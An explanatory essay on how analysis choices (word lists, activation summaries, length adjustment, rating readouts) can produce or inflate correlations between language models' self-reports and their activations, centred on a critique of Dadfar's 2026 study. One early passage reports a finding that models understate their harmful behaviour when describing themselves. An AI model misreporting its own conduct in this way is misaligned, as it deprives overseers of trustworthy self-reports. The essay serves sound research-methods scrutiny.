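# Researcher degrees of freedom in studies that correlate language models' self-reports with their activations

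## How self-reports are compared with activations, and where choices enter

A large language model is a program that generates text. If a user asks it about itself, it produces statements about its own processing or state, such as that its processing keeps looping or that its happiness is 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. These statements are called self-reports, whether or not they are true or the model feels anything. Researchers can also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes, and test whether they correlate with the self-reports. Some studies find that they do. But researchers make many decisions about what to count and what to measure, and different, equally defensible decisions can lead to a different answer.

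Anthropic already uses self-reports when it assesses the welfare of its Claude models. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, drew on the model's ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews. The November documentation for Mythos 5.2 also included a welfare assessment, in which Mowshowitz found few surprises (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Others want to use self-reports for oversight. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li hopes that models trained to describe themselves faithfully could catch their own hallucinations or unsafe plans before they answer.

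Self-reports have predicted models' behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that asking a model how it would act barely predicts what it does, and that models understate their harmful behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), self-reports correlated with human ratings of the models' behaviour at an average of 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Self-reports might still track some internal state that these tests did not measure, so a correlation with the model's activations would be valuable evidence if further tests confirmed it.

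### From a text to two numbers

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers and revises that list at each of a series of stages, called layers. These lists are the model's activations. Qwen 2.5-32B, a model anyone can download, has 64 layers and lists of 5,120 numbers, so it produces about 328,000 numbers per token, or nearly a billion for a text of 3,000 tokens.

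A correlation needs one number per text, so the researcher reduces the activations to an activation summary, discarding almost all of the information in them. The summary might be the largest norm in the text, where the norm measures the overall size of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). It might instead come from a probe. To build a probe for happiness, researchers record activations while the model writes under an instruction to be happy, then under an instruction to be sad, and take the difference between the two averages. That difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the position of any new activation along it serves as a score.

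Researchers must also turn the self-report into a number. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) counted words such as "loop" in long texts and compared the counts with activation summaries. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had models rate their state from 0 to 9 and compared the ratings with probe outputs.

### Correlation, chance and power

Suppose a researcher has five complete texts, or runs, and wants to know whether the runs with more loop words also have higher activation summaries. The figures in this example are invented.

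| Run | Count of "loop" and "recursive" | Count with "cyclical" added | Activation summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| E | 4 | 6 | 0.5 |

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 to 1. It is a fraction. The numerator is the sum, over all runs, of each run's difference from the average count times its difference from the average summary. The denominator is the square root of the product of two sums, the squared count differences and the squared summary differences. For the first column of counts, the numerator is 0.8 and the squared differences add up to 10 for the counts and 0.1 for the summaries, so r = 0.8/√(10 × 0.1) = 0.8.

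With only five runs, a correlation this strong can arise by chance. The null hypothesis is that the counts and summaries are unrelated, which would make all 120 ways of pairing the five counts with the five summaries equally likely. Of these pairings, 16 give an r of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8, so the p-value is 16/120, or 0.13. This is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The correlation is not significant at the conventional threshold of p < 0.05.

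Suppose the researcher also counts "cyclical" as a loop word, which is plausible. The texts and activations stay the same, but the correlation between the counts and the summaries rises to r = 1. Only 2 of the 120 pairings give a correlation that high, so p drops to 0.017.

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real relation. Dadfar calculated that a study with 50 runs has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.38. If the true correlation is 0.2, the chance falls below 30%. Low power also makes the correlations that studies do detect look too large. With 50 runs, r has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so any study that detects a true correlation of 0.2 will overstate it.

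### The steps from prompt to published result

Researchers first choose the prompt. Dadfar asked for 1,000 numbered observations of what happens when the model processes the question "what are you?", and wrote a second version that told the model it was only pattern-matching. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that framing alone can shift what models report about themselves. Researchers also choose the model's family, size and version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the selection of each token is. They must then decide how many runs to generate and how long the runs may be. Dadfar's main analyses used 50 runs per model, while Martorell and Bianchi generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. Researchers who look at results as they arrive must also decide when to stop collecting data.

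The researcher then chooses how to score the self-report. For a word count, this means deciding which words to group together and whether to use the raw total or a rate per thousand characters. Ratings also require a choice. Martorell and Bianchi could have used the digit the model prints, but they used the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If a model puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8, the weighted average is 7.4, while the printed digit is 7 or 8.

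For the activations, the researcher chooses a layer and which tokens to include, for example the whole response or only the token just before the answer. They must then reduce the remaining numbers to one, using their maximum, average, spread, or a more elaborate summary.

Researchers decide which runs to exclude when some go wrong. Dadfar dropped nine of 50 runs from one comparison because the text had degenerated into repetition, and reported the result both with and without them. Researchers also choose the statistical test. A few extreme runs can strongly affect Pearson's r, while a rank correlation uses only the order of the values, and researchers can adjust either one for text length. Finally, they decide which of the computed correlations to report in the abstract, which to put in an appendix and which to leave out.

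A specification is one complete set of these choices. The path from prompt to report has nine steps if layer and token position count as one, so even two defensible options at each step would make 512 specifications.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered this problem first. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices in collecting, measuring and analysing data that a researcher could defensibly have made differently. They used simulations to measure how often these choices lead to false positives. In each simulation, they drew random numbers for two groups of 20 from the same distribution, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. They ran 15,000 simulations for each set of choices and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was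 significant.

| Freedom the researcher has | False positives at p < 0.05 | Nearest counterpart in a self-report study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | One specification, fixed in advance |
| Two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Two activation summaries |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More runs after a disappointing result |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | Adjusting for text length, or not |
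| Three conditions, any of which may be dropped | 12.6% | Several prompts, not all reported |
| All four | 60.7% | |

"False-Positive Psychology" also used an experiment on people to show how such choices can produce a false result. Undergraduates who had listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040). That analysis adjusted for the age of each participant's father, and without the adjustment p was 0.33. The data were real, but the first write-up left out a third song, the participants who heard it, and about a dozen other questions on the form.

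The percentages in the table come from small two-group experiments and do not carry over directly to correlations. How much a choice inflates error depends on how different the options are. Simmons and colleagues used two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5, and noted that less similar measures would have produced more false positives. Neighbouring layers of a model often hold similar information, so trying 80 layers inflates error much less than trying 80 unrelated measures, though it still gives researchers far more freedom than a choice between two options.

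Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one analysis can still have an inflated false-positive rate if the choice of analysis depended on the data. They write a test fixed in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices of coding, exclusion and comparison. They think researchers commonly run T(y; φ(y)) instead, where there is still one test but the choices would have been different had the data been different. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a maths test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. If the researcher sees one of these patterns, tests it once and gets p <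 0.05, the chance of finding at least one pattern that qualified was still much higher than 5%.

Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to question researchers about analyses they never ran, because a p-value depends on what they would have done with data that never occurred. The argument is sound, but a choice made after seeing only part of the data need not affect the p-value. In the five-run example, a researcher who adds "cyclical" after reading the texts, before anyone has computed an activation, does no harm to the p-value, because all 120 pairings are still equally likely under the null hypothesis. Adding the word after noticing that run E had the highest activation summary does harm it, because the choice then depends on the pairing being tested. Gelman and Loken also grant that forking paths would matter little where real effects and samples are large and measurements are precise.

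### Why language models make the problem worse

In psychology, the cost of participants somewhat limits how many versions of an experiment researchers can run. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) points out that running another configuration of a model experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, and proposes that researchers publicly register their choices beforehand. Machine-learning benchmarks are also cheap to rerun, but they have fixed test sets and agreed metrics, whereas behavioural experiments on models have no standard protocol and often no principled default. Vaccaro lists 31 kinds of choice in such experiments, from prompt wording to the handling of refusals. None of them concerns activations, so studies that also measure activations involve further choices beyond the applicable ones on this list.

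Dadfar used five groups of words and six activation measures for Llama 3.1-70B, a model with 80 layers. Dadfar recorded activations for the correlations at only one layer, but a researcher free to choose any layer would have 5 × 6 × 80 = 2,400 possible correlations. Even if there were no real relation in any of them, about 120 would be expected to fall below p = 0.05. The field has no agreed measure that would narrow the choice. Li notes that researchers have defined introspection in different ways and measured it in many more, and Martorell and Bianchi found few earlier studies that compared a self-report with an internal measure of the same state.

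The low cost also helps sceptics check the results. Dadfar ran the experiments on the smaller Llama model on a consumer graphics card and rented data-centre chips for the larger one. Anyone with similar hardware can generate 50 fresh runs and apply the published choices to them unchanged, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit new participants.

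## A study that matched introspective words to activation measures

In February 2026 Dadfar reported that the words a model chooses when it describes its own processing correspond to its activations. For example, runs of Llama 3.1 70B with more words such as "loop" had activations whose overall size changed more smoothly from one token to the next. Dadfar concluded that self-reports can, under the right conditions, "reliably track internal computational states". A version from 9 February gave the same headline correlations but made the stronger claim that self-reports can provide "veridical information" about those states. A later attempt to replicate the study failed, according to *Replication Data* (2026).

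### The prompt and the models

The model must write all 1,000 numbered observations, or "pulls", in a single response. It should not answer the question "what are you?", but it may invent words for whatever it finds. It should finish with one final word or none. The prompt contains none of the words that Dadfar later counted.

Dadfar chose this length, thinking that a model gives a stock answer from its training when asked a short question about itself, and that this answer will run out before 1,000 observations. Early in one Llama run, the model described a brief pause and named it "Cerebral Hiccup". After observation 900, it described "self-similar patterns that repeat at different scales". Dadfar assumes that late text like this reveals more about the model's processing. Some runs were also too short to contain 1,000 real observations. Fourteen of the 50 Qwen runs had at most about 5,120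 tokens, or about five per observation, including its number.

Dadfar first tried the method in 145 runs of Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Thinking. All three models used words such as "shimmer", "loop" and "resonance". The prompt's framing strongly affected the final words. Under a neutral prompt, all 34 final words evoked experience, such as "wondering". Under a prompt that told the model it was just processing, 91% of 37 final words were mechanical, such as "process".

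The companies that make those models do not release their activations, so the correlations come from two downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. Both ran in 4-bit form, which saves memory by storing the numbers a model learned in training less precisely. Dadfar did not check whether the results hold at full precision. Dadfar ran each model 50 times under the neutral prompt and recorded activations at one layer per model, chosen after a sweep through all the layers. Dadfar also ran Llama in 70 pairs, each with one ordinary run and one under steering, which alters a model's activations while it writes.

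### The reported correlations

The table gives the main results. Each label in the second column stands for a group of related words. Autocorrelation is the correlation between the norms at consecutive tokens, and norm variability is the standard deviation of the norms in a run. Low-frequency power measures how strongly the norm rises and falls in slow waves. The last column gives the correlation in descriptive texts, which use the same words to describe external things such as roller coasters.

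| Runs | Words | Activation summary | r | Rank correlation | r in descriptive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 50 unsteered | loop | Autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Llama, 50 unsteered | surge | Maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Llama, 70 steered | shimmer | Norm variability | 0.33 | 0.31 | None reported |
| Llama, change within 70 pairs | shimmer | Norm variability | 0.36 | 0.39 | None reported |
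| Qwen, 50 unsteered | mirror | Low-frequency power | 0.62 | 0.57 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 50 unsteered | expand | Low-frequency power | 0.58 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Qwen, 50 unsteered | resonance | Maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

All the correlations in the introspective runs are significant at p < 0.05, by either method. Qwen's are stronger than Llama's unsteered ones when measured by r, as Dadfar notes, but in the rank correlations only "mirror" is stronger, and "expand" and "resonance" are slightly weaker than both Llama pairs. A few extreme runs probably account for much of the difference, since removing outliers lowers r to 0.38 for "expand" and 0.30 for "resonance", but only to 0.54 for "mirror".

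### The descriptive control

Dadfar's main argument rests on the last column. Dadfar tested whether the word "loop", or the kind of sentence it appears in, comes with higher autocorrelation whatever the text is about. Llama wrote 25 texts about things that loop, five each on roller coasters, knitting, music production, feedback systems and highway interchanges. These texts averaged 39 loop words, compared with 4.4 in the introspective runs, yet the correlation between loop words and autocorrelation was only 0.05. Dadfar argues that if the words themselves were responsible, the correlation should have appeared here too. The correlations for the three Qwen pairs also disappeared in descriptive texts.

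"Surge" did not pass the control. Its correlation with the maximum norm was higher in descriptive texts about ocean waves, financial markets and similar topics (0.60) than in the introspective runs, so Dadfar classed it as a general link between vocabulary and activations, not one specific to introspection. The study deserves credit for using a control that a word could fail and for reporting the failure. The result also shows how a correlation can arise without self-monitoring. A model computes its activations from the text so far, including its own words, so the words can affect the activations. Dadfar accepts this explanation for "surge". The main reason to reject it for "loop" is the result from the descriptive texts, but 25 texts are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

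The control texts also differ from the introspective runs in more than subject. The introspective runs are long numbered lists, whereas the control texts are ordinary descriptive prose, such as an essay on roller coasters. The correlation might depend on the list format, or on how a model's writing changes over a very long list, rather than on the model examining itself. *Replication Data* supports an explanation of this kind, because it attributes the underlying patterns to long generation in general.

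Dadfar had already used a prompt format that could have separated the effect of the subject from the effect of the format. In ten of the earlier sessions, the prompt asked for 1,500 numbered pulls describing a forest at dawn, and the responses contained no introspective words. Those sessions used closed models, so there were no activations to compare. Asking Llama for 1,000 numbered observations of a roller coaster would have changed the subject and kept the format.

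Dadfar lists "shimmer" among five pairs whose correlations vanish in descriptive texts, but gives the control correlation for only the other four. Dadfar describes Llama texts written to elicit "loop" and "surge" words but none for "shimmer", and lists Qwen's descriptive texts but not Llama's among the archived data. Even ordinary descriptive texts would have been a poor control, because the "shimmer" correlation comes from steered runs. A proper control would steer the model while it described, say, light on water.

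### What the steering experiments add

To steer a model, researchers add a chosen direction to its activations as it writes. Dadfar built an "introspection direction" from the word "glint". The smaller Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten texts in which it looked for "glints" in its own processing and ten about light glinting off a lake. The direction is the difference between the average activations at the word "glint" in the two sets. Dadfar describes the extraction only for the 8B model, whose activation lists have 4,096 numbers. The 70B model's lists have 8,192, so it must have needed a separate direction.

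In the 70B model, steering raised the number of introspective words per 1,000 characters from 13.84 to 16.59, and from 10.50 to 13.55 under a prompt insisting that the model was only pattern-matching. The frequency of mechanical words such as "statistical" hardly changed. The pattern-matching prompt lowered the density of introspective words by 1.17 standard deviations, about twice as much as steering raised it (0.59).

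When the model wrote a recipe, wrote code and explained photosynthesis under steering, it used at most two introspective words across all three tasks, so the direction does not simply insert such words everywhere. Still, the texts used to derive the direction differ in topic and in the meaning of "glint", as well as in whether the model is examining itself. On 40 new prompts, the direction separated introspective prompts from ordinary ones with one exception, a prompt about computer processors that scored high because the word "processing" appeared repeatedly. The direction may therefore partly reflect talk about processing of any kind.

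Steering also tests something different from the correlations. It shows that changing activations can make a model use more introspective words, but not that the model uses them more accurately. A causal test of the "loop" result would require changing the autocorrelation and checking whether the model then wrote "loop" more often. Dadfar did not do this, and does not report a "loop" correlation for either the steered or the unsteered runs in the 70 pairs. Unless the 70 unsteered runs overlap with the original 50, they could have been used to test the paper's main finding a second time.

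Dadfar does report a paired result for "shimmer" words. Steering made the norms more variable, and runs with larger increases in variability tended to gain more "shimmer" words (r = 0.36). Dadfar says this "closes the causal loop". Comparing within pairs is supposed to remove individual differences, as in a study that measures people before and after a treatment. But all 140 runs come from the same model, and Dadfar does not explain what links the two runs in a pair. Dadfar also says that "shimmer" words were absent without steering. If so, the change in the count equals the count in the steered run, and the 0.36 largely repeats the 0.33 from the steered runs alone.

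There is a further problem with measuring norms at the layer being steered. If h is the activation at some token, d the direction (with a length of 1) and α the steering strength, the squared norm after steering is

‖h + αd‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h·d) + α²

The middle term depends on how closely h already points along the introspection direction. It can be large here, because α was 2.5 and the highest norms in Llama's descriptive texts about surges averaged only about 3. Dadfar does not specify whether the activations were recorded before or after the direction was added. If they were recorded after, "norm variability" partly measures how much the text moves in and out of introspective language, and a correlation with an introspective word would be unsurprising. If they were recorded before, steering could have changed the activations at that layer only by changing the text. The correlation does not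 show in either case that the model detected the variability and reported it.

### The limits Dadfar acknowledges

Dadfar did not preregister the word groups or the pairings, but says that the groups came from the earlier work on closed models, before any activation data existed, and that the pairings followed from the words' meanings. Dadfar ran no steering experiment on Qwen, so the evidence for that model is purely correlational. Dadfar also cautions that correspondence is not self-knowledge, since some process in the model might produce accurate reports without anything like awareness or understanding.

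A more damaging limitation is that all the correlations compare whole runs with each other. For future work, Dadfar proposes testing whether autocorrelation is higher in the passages where "loop" appears than elsewhere in the same run. Without this test, something that varies between runs, such as text length, could explain the correlations by raising both the word count and the activation summary, even if the two have no connection from moment to moment. The method already records activations at every token, so the test might not need any new runs.

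### Whether Qwen replicates the Llama result

Dadfar presents Qwen as a replication in a second architecture. Both models produced words during introspection that correlated with activation summaries, and Dadfar sees the "same underlying principle" in both. But the significant pairs of words and measures differ. Llama's "loop" correlated with autocorrelation, while Qwen's "mirror" and "expand" correlated with low-frequency power. Qwen also wrote "loop" and "surge", but the paper does not report the correlation between Qwen's "loop" words and autocorrelation, which was the most direct test of whether the Llama finding extends to another model.

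*Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology* distinguishes direct replications, which follow the original protocol exactly, from conceptual ones, which test the same hypothesis with a different method, such as a different way of measuring the variables. The Qwen test could count as a conceptual replication if the hypothesis is that every model has some introspective words that track some feature of its activations. Models with different training might well use different words for similar internal states, but such a broad hypothesis is very hard to contradict. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, propose that a study is a replication if any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim. If Qwen's "loop" words had tracked autocorrelation, that would have supported Dadfar's claim. A different pairing of words and measure also counted as support,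 so perhaps only a complete absence of significant pairs would have counted against it.

Qwen would probably have shown at least one significant correlation even if its words and activations were unrelated. Three word groups and six activation summaries (the five that Dadfar kept for Qwen, plus a mid-frequency version of spectral power that also appears in the results) make 18 pairs. If the 18 tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The Qwen analysis therefore mainly repeats the procedure of looking for pairs that correlate.

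The rank correlations for "expand" (p = 0.031) and "resonance" (p = 0.027) are about what chance might produce in 18 attempts, but "mirror" has p < 0.0001 by either method, which is far too low for chance alone. The correlation could still have a mundane cause such as text length. To find out, researchers would need to generate new Qwen runs and test "mirror" against low-frequency power, with the words and the calculation fixed beforehand. A positive result would support the "mirror" finding in Qwen, but "loop" and autocorrelation would still need a separate test in new Llama runs.

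## Choosing and counting the words

Dadfar turned each run into a number by sorting words into groups and adding up how often the words in each group appeared.

| Model | Group | Words counted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | loop | loop, recursive, circular, iteration, cyclical |
| Llama | surge | surge, intensify, crescendo, amplify, spike |
| Llama | shimmer | shimmer, flicker, glimmer, waver |
| Llama | pulse | pulse, rhythm, beat, throb |
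| Llama | void | void, silence, abyss, empty, absence |
| Qwen | mirror | mirror, reflect, reflection |
| Qwen | expand | expand, widen, broaden, stretch |
| Qwen | resonance | resonate, resonance, echo, reverberate, vibrate |

### Which words belong together

Dadfar grouped the words by meaning. "Recursive" presumably counts as a loop word because a recursive process works on its own output, and "empty" goes with "void" because both suggest that something is missing. Other groupings would be just as defensible. Programmers often treat loops and recursion as alternatives, and "iteration" might refer only to the next item in a numbered list. "Echo" is a resonance word for Qwen but is in no group for Llama. The shimmer group includes "glimmer" but not "glint", although steered Llama runs used both. Dadfar may have left out "glint" as a precaution, having derived the steering direction from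 that word.

The most doubtful choice is "reflect" in Qwen's mirror group. When a model examines itself, "I reflect on the question" means "I think about the question". In Dadfar's descriptive texts about lakes, glass and polished metal, the same word refers to light. Qwen used mirror words 71 times per run during introspection and 206 times per descriptive text, but the two totals may largely count different senses. The descriptive control therefore holds only the spelling constant. Counting "mirror" and "reflect" separately would show which of them produces the correlation of 0.62 with low-frequency power.

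Even when researchers agree on a list, the total depends on how the program matches words. In one Llama passage that Dadfar prints, the phrase "Self-Reference Loop" appears twice, along with "Cognitive Loops" and "recursively". A program that accepts only whole words from the list finds two loop words there, while one that also accepts longer words containing a listed word finds four.

If "loop" stays in the group and researchers can include or omit each of the other four words, there are 16 possible lists. Making "recursion", "cycle" and "repeat" optional too gives 128. These lists overlap, so they might all give similar results, especially if "loop" makes up most of the total. But Llama's introspective runs contained only 4.4 loop words on average, so dropping a word that appears twice in some runs and never in others could change which runs have the highest counts, and therefore change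 the correlation.

### When Dadfar fixed the lists

Dadfar gives two accounts of when the words were chosen. In one, the groups came from the earlier work on closed models, before any activation data existed. But in the methods section, Dadfar defines the groups by clustering terms that emerged in runs of the downloadable models.

Both accounts could be true if the closed models supplied the themes and the downloadable models supplied the exact words. But the themes match only in part. Dadfar lists "shimmer", "resonance", "pulse", "loop", "fold" and "quickening" as examples of the vocabulary that the closed models shared. Four of these became groups. The list does not include "mirror" and "expand", which gave Qwen's strongest correlations, or "surge" and "void". The closed models may have used these words too, but the paper's examples do not establish that.

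Dadfar recorded activations while the models wrote. If the lists came from the same runs as the correlations, the activation data already existed when Dadfar made the lists. This would do no harm if Dadfar finished the lists before comparing any words with any activations, for the same reason that adding "cyclical" early did no harm in the five-run example. A dated copy of the lists would show whether Dadfar finished them before making any comparisons.

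All three word groups that Dadfar reports for Qwen produced a significant correlation, but Dadfar gives no results for the "loop", "surge" and "shimmer" words that also appear in Qwen's output. This is a reason for caution, because if Dadfar tested these words and then left them out, the choice of groups depended on the results.

### Totals, rates and presence

Dadfar used raw totals for the correlations but introspective words per 1,000 characters for the steering experiments. A researcher could also record only whether a run contains any word from the group. The figures below are invented, and their activation summary rises with text length.

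| Run | Tokens | Loop words | Loop words per 1,000 tokens | Any loop word (1 = yes) | Activation summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 6,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 |
| D | 8,000 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| E | 10,000 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the summary | 1.00 | 0.68 | −0.43 | 0.35 | |

The same five texts give a strong positive correlation, a moderate negative one or a weak positive one, depending on how the researcher scores them.

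Scoring by presence makes most sense for rare words. "Shimmer" hardly changed in most of Dadfar's 70 steered pairs, so a few runs that used it repeatedly could strongly influence a correlation based on totals. Scoring by presence would limit the effect of those runs, and of any run that gets stuck repeating one line. It would be useless for Qwen's mirror words, because at 71 per run, nearly every run would probably score 1.

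Dividing a word count by text length corrects for differences in length only if the expected count grows in proportion to length. Suppose a model writes about five loop words however long its text is. Its rate then falls as its texts get longer, so dividing by length creates a negative correlation between the rate and any activation summary that rises with length, even if the count itself is unrelated to that summary.

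### How length creates a correlation

Text length is a confound because longer texts contain more of almost every word. Any activation summary that rises with length will therefore correlate with the word count, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

Partial correlation is the standard way to check for one. The researcher predicts the word count from length with a straight line, predicts the activation summary from length in the same way, and correlates what the two predictions leave unexplained. Write w for the word count, s for the summary and L for length, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best straight-line prediction of w is then r(w,L) × L, where r(w,L) is the correlation between words and length. The unexplained parts are

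w − r(w,L) × L and s − r(s,L) × L

Multiplying them together and averaging over the runs gives r(w,s) − r(w,L) × r(s,L). Their variances are 1 − r(w,L)² and 1 − r(s,L)². The partial correlation is therefore

[r(w,s) − r(w,L) × r(s,L)] / √[(1 − r(w,L)²) × (1 − r(s,L)²)]

Suppose words and summary each correlate 0.6 with length and are otherwise unrelated. Their raw correlation is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With 50 runs, this has a p-value of about 0.01, so it would look like a finding. The partial correlation controlling for length is zero, because its numerator is 0.36 − 0.36.

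Dadfar found a correlation of 0.44 between loop words and autocorrelation. If both correlated 0.66 with length, length would account for essentially all of it. If both correlated only 0.5 with length, the partial correlation controlling for length would be 0.25, which is not significant with 50 runs.

Dadfar does not report this partial correlation for the introspective runs. Dadfar did adjust for length in the descriptive texts about surges, and the correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.58. The same adjustment for "loop" would have required only the length of each run.

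### The control words

Dadfar used ordinary words to look for a length confound in the 50 Llama runs. If loop words correlate with autocorrelation only because longer runs have more of everything, then words like "the" should correlate with it too. Dadfar tested ten words ("the", "and", "processing", "system", "question", "pull", "word", "that", "what" and "observe") against five activation summaries, for 50 tests in total. Sixteen were significant, compared with about 2.5 expected by chance.

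Dadfar found that the significant results clustered on spectral power, where "the" reached a correlation of 0.65, higher than any introspective word in either model. Dadfar concluded that spectral power depends on length and, in later tests, divided it by the number of tokens. But only ten of the 50 tests involved spectral power, so at least six of the 16 significant results came from the 40 tests of other summaries, where chance would produce about two. This excess is only suggestive, because the counts of common words rise and fall together, so one accidental pattern could make several tests significant at once.

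The count of "pull", the prompt's name for an observation, correlated 0.40 with autocorrelation, compared with 0.44 for loop words. Dadfar explains that "pull" follows the dynamics of the output "by design", and argues that loop words predict autocorrelation in a way that common words do not. A gap of 0.04 cannot support that argument, because with 50 runs the 95% confidence interval for the loop correlation extends from about 0.18 to 0.64. If the layout of a run or the number of observations in it can produce the correlation for "pull", it might also produce the one for loop words.

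Other control words count in Dadfar's favour. All of them except "pull" correlated less than 0.32 with autocorrelation, including "the". If how often a run uses "the" is a good guide to its length, then length and autocorrelation are probably only weakly related. If their correlation were 0.32, loop words would have to correlate with length at 0.44/0.32, or about 1.4, for length to explain the whole loop result, and no correlation can exceed 1. If loop words correlated 0.6 with length, the partial correlation controlling for length would be 0.33, which is still significant.

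So Dadfar's figures suggest that length in the simple sense explains only part of the loop result. This assumes that the count of "the" is a good substitute for length, which it may not be, because some of Llama's runs consist of clipped entries with few articles, while others use full sentences. A run's token count would be a better measure, and Dadfar has published data from the 50 runs, so the calculation should not require a new experiment.

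The comparison is also uneven because it sets a group of five uncommon words against single words that are mostly very common. A fairer test would draw thousands of random groups of five words, each with about the same total count as the loop group, and count how many correlate with autocorrelation at 0.44 or more. If one group in five did, the loop result would be unremarkable.

### Dadfar's reason for not adjusting

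Dadfar chose not to adjust the word counts for length, arguing that length is a result of introspection. On this view, a model that examines itself more deeply writes more text and uses more introspective words, so adjusting for length would remove part of what the study is meant to measure.

The worry is legitimate in principle, because adjusting for length can hide a real relation. Suppose that depth of self-examination is a real property of a run, that it correlates at 0.6 with each of the word count, the activation summary and the length, and that these three are otherwise unrelated. Each pair of them will then correlate at 0.36. Adjusting for length reduces the correlation between the word count and the summary to (0.36 − 0.36²)/(1 − 0.36²), or 0.26. With 50 runs, that reduction is enough to make a significant result insignificant.

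But in this case the correlation shrinks without disappearing. It would disappear only if length were a perfect measure of depth, and then the introspective words would give no information about the activations beyond the token count. Dadfar claims that the choice of words carries information about the model's processing. Supporting this claim requires showing that the words predict the activations better than the amount of text does.

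If length is part of introspection, then the correlation of 0.65 between "the" and spectral power is too, but Dadfar rightly treats that correlation as an artifact.

Runs also differ in length for more ordinary reasons. A model may stop long before the thousandth observation, summarise a block of observations in one line, or get stuck repeating itself until it reaches the 32,000-token limit. None of these is obviously connected to how deeply the model examines itself. Dadfar's premise could be checked by comparing rates. If deeper examination produces both longer texts and more introspective vocabulary, longer runs should have more introspective words per 1,000 tokens. If the rate stays the same, longer runs contain more introspective words only because they contain more words overall.

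Dadfar also responds to the length problem by citing the descriptive texts, which were longer than the introspective runs and had more loop words, yet showed no correlation. Dadfar ruled out a frequency effect on similar grounds in a forum comment posted as ZackDadfar.

This argument fails because a length confound depends on how much length varies between runs, not on the average length. If 25 essays are all long but nearly equal in length, length cannot produce a correlation among them, however many loop words they contain. The introspective runs could vary much more, because a model asked for 1,000 observations may write all of them or stop early. To use the descriptive texts as evidence against a length confound, Dadfar would need to show that their lengths varied about as much as those of the introspective runs.

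### The failed replication

*Replication Data*, posted in March 2026 with data and code, reports in its summary that Dadfar's result "does not survive length correction or cross-model validation". The summary does confirm that the output settles into a repeating pattern (a limit cycle) and that its vocabulary narrows, but it attributes both to long generation.

The failure under length correction is more damaging than the failure across models, because it concerns the weakness that Dadfar's analysis did not resolve. The failure across models is harder to interpret because Dadfar had already reported different pairs for different models. If the replication tested the same pair in new models, a negative result would limit the finding to Llama but not refute it there.

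The summary does not give the correlations, the number of runs, the models or the method of correcting for length. A replication with only 50 runs could easily miss a weak relation, and dividing by length can give a different answer from calculating a partial correlation. The replication is a good reason to doubt the original result, but the summary does not show how much the correlation fell.

Limit cycles could produce a correlation between the count of "loop" and the autocorrelation of activation norms, and adjusting for length might not remove this effect. When a run starts repeating a few lines, its activation norms will probably repeat too, which could raise their autocorrelation. If one of the repeated lines contains "loop", the count rises with each repetition. Dadfar excluded repetitive runs from a steering comparison for this reason.

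Repetition could also lead a model to use loop words because the model can read everything it has written so far. If its recent observations are repetitive, "loop" fairly describes the text, and the model can choose the word without any access to its own activations. The self-report would be accurate in a sense, but a human reader could have said the same from the text alone. Researchers could test this by measuring how repetitive each run is, for example from the share of its phrases that have appeared before, and calculating the correlation between loop words and autocorrelation with repetition held constant. They could also count each repeated line only once.

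### Reading a number from a rating

Numeric ratings avoid the problem of word lists, but researchers still have to choose how to read them. They can take the most probable digit, sample a digit from the model's probabilities, or use the probability-weighted average.

In an earlier version of their study, Martorell and Bianchi compared these methods in 40 ten-turn conversations with Llama 3.2 3B. The most probable digit hardly varied. For impulsivity, it was the same in all 40 conversations at each of the first eight turns. Sampling gave somewhat more varied ratings, but they thought the added variation was only noise. They adopted the weighted average, which led to a different conclusion about one of the four states.

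| State | Change per turn, most probable digit | Change per turn, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| Interest | 0.14 | 0.099 |
| Focus | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| Impulsivity | 0.002 (not significant) | −0.013 |

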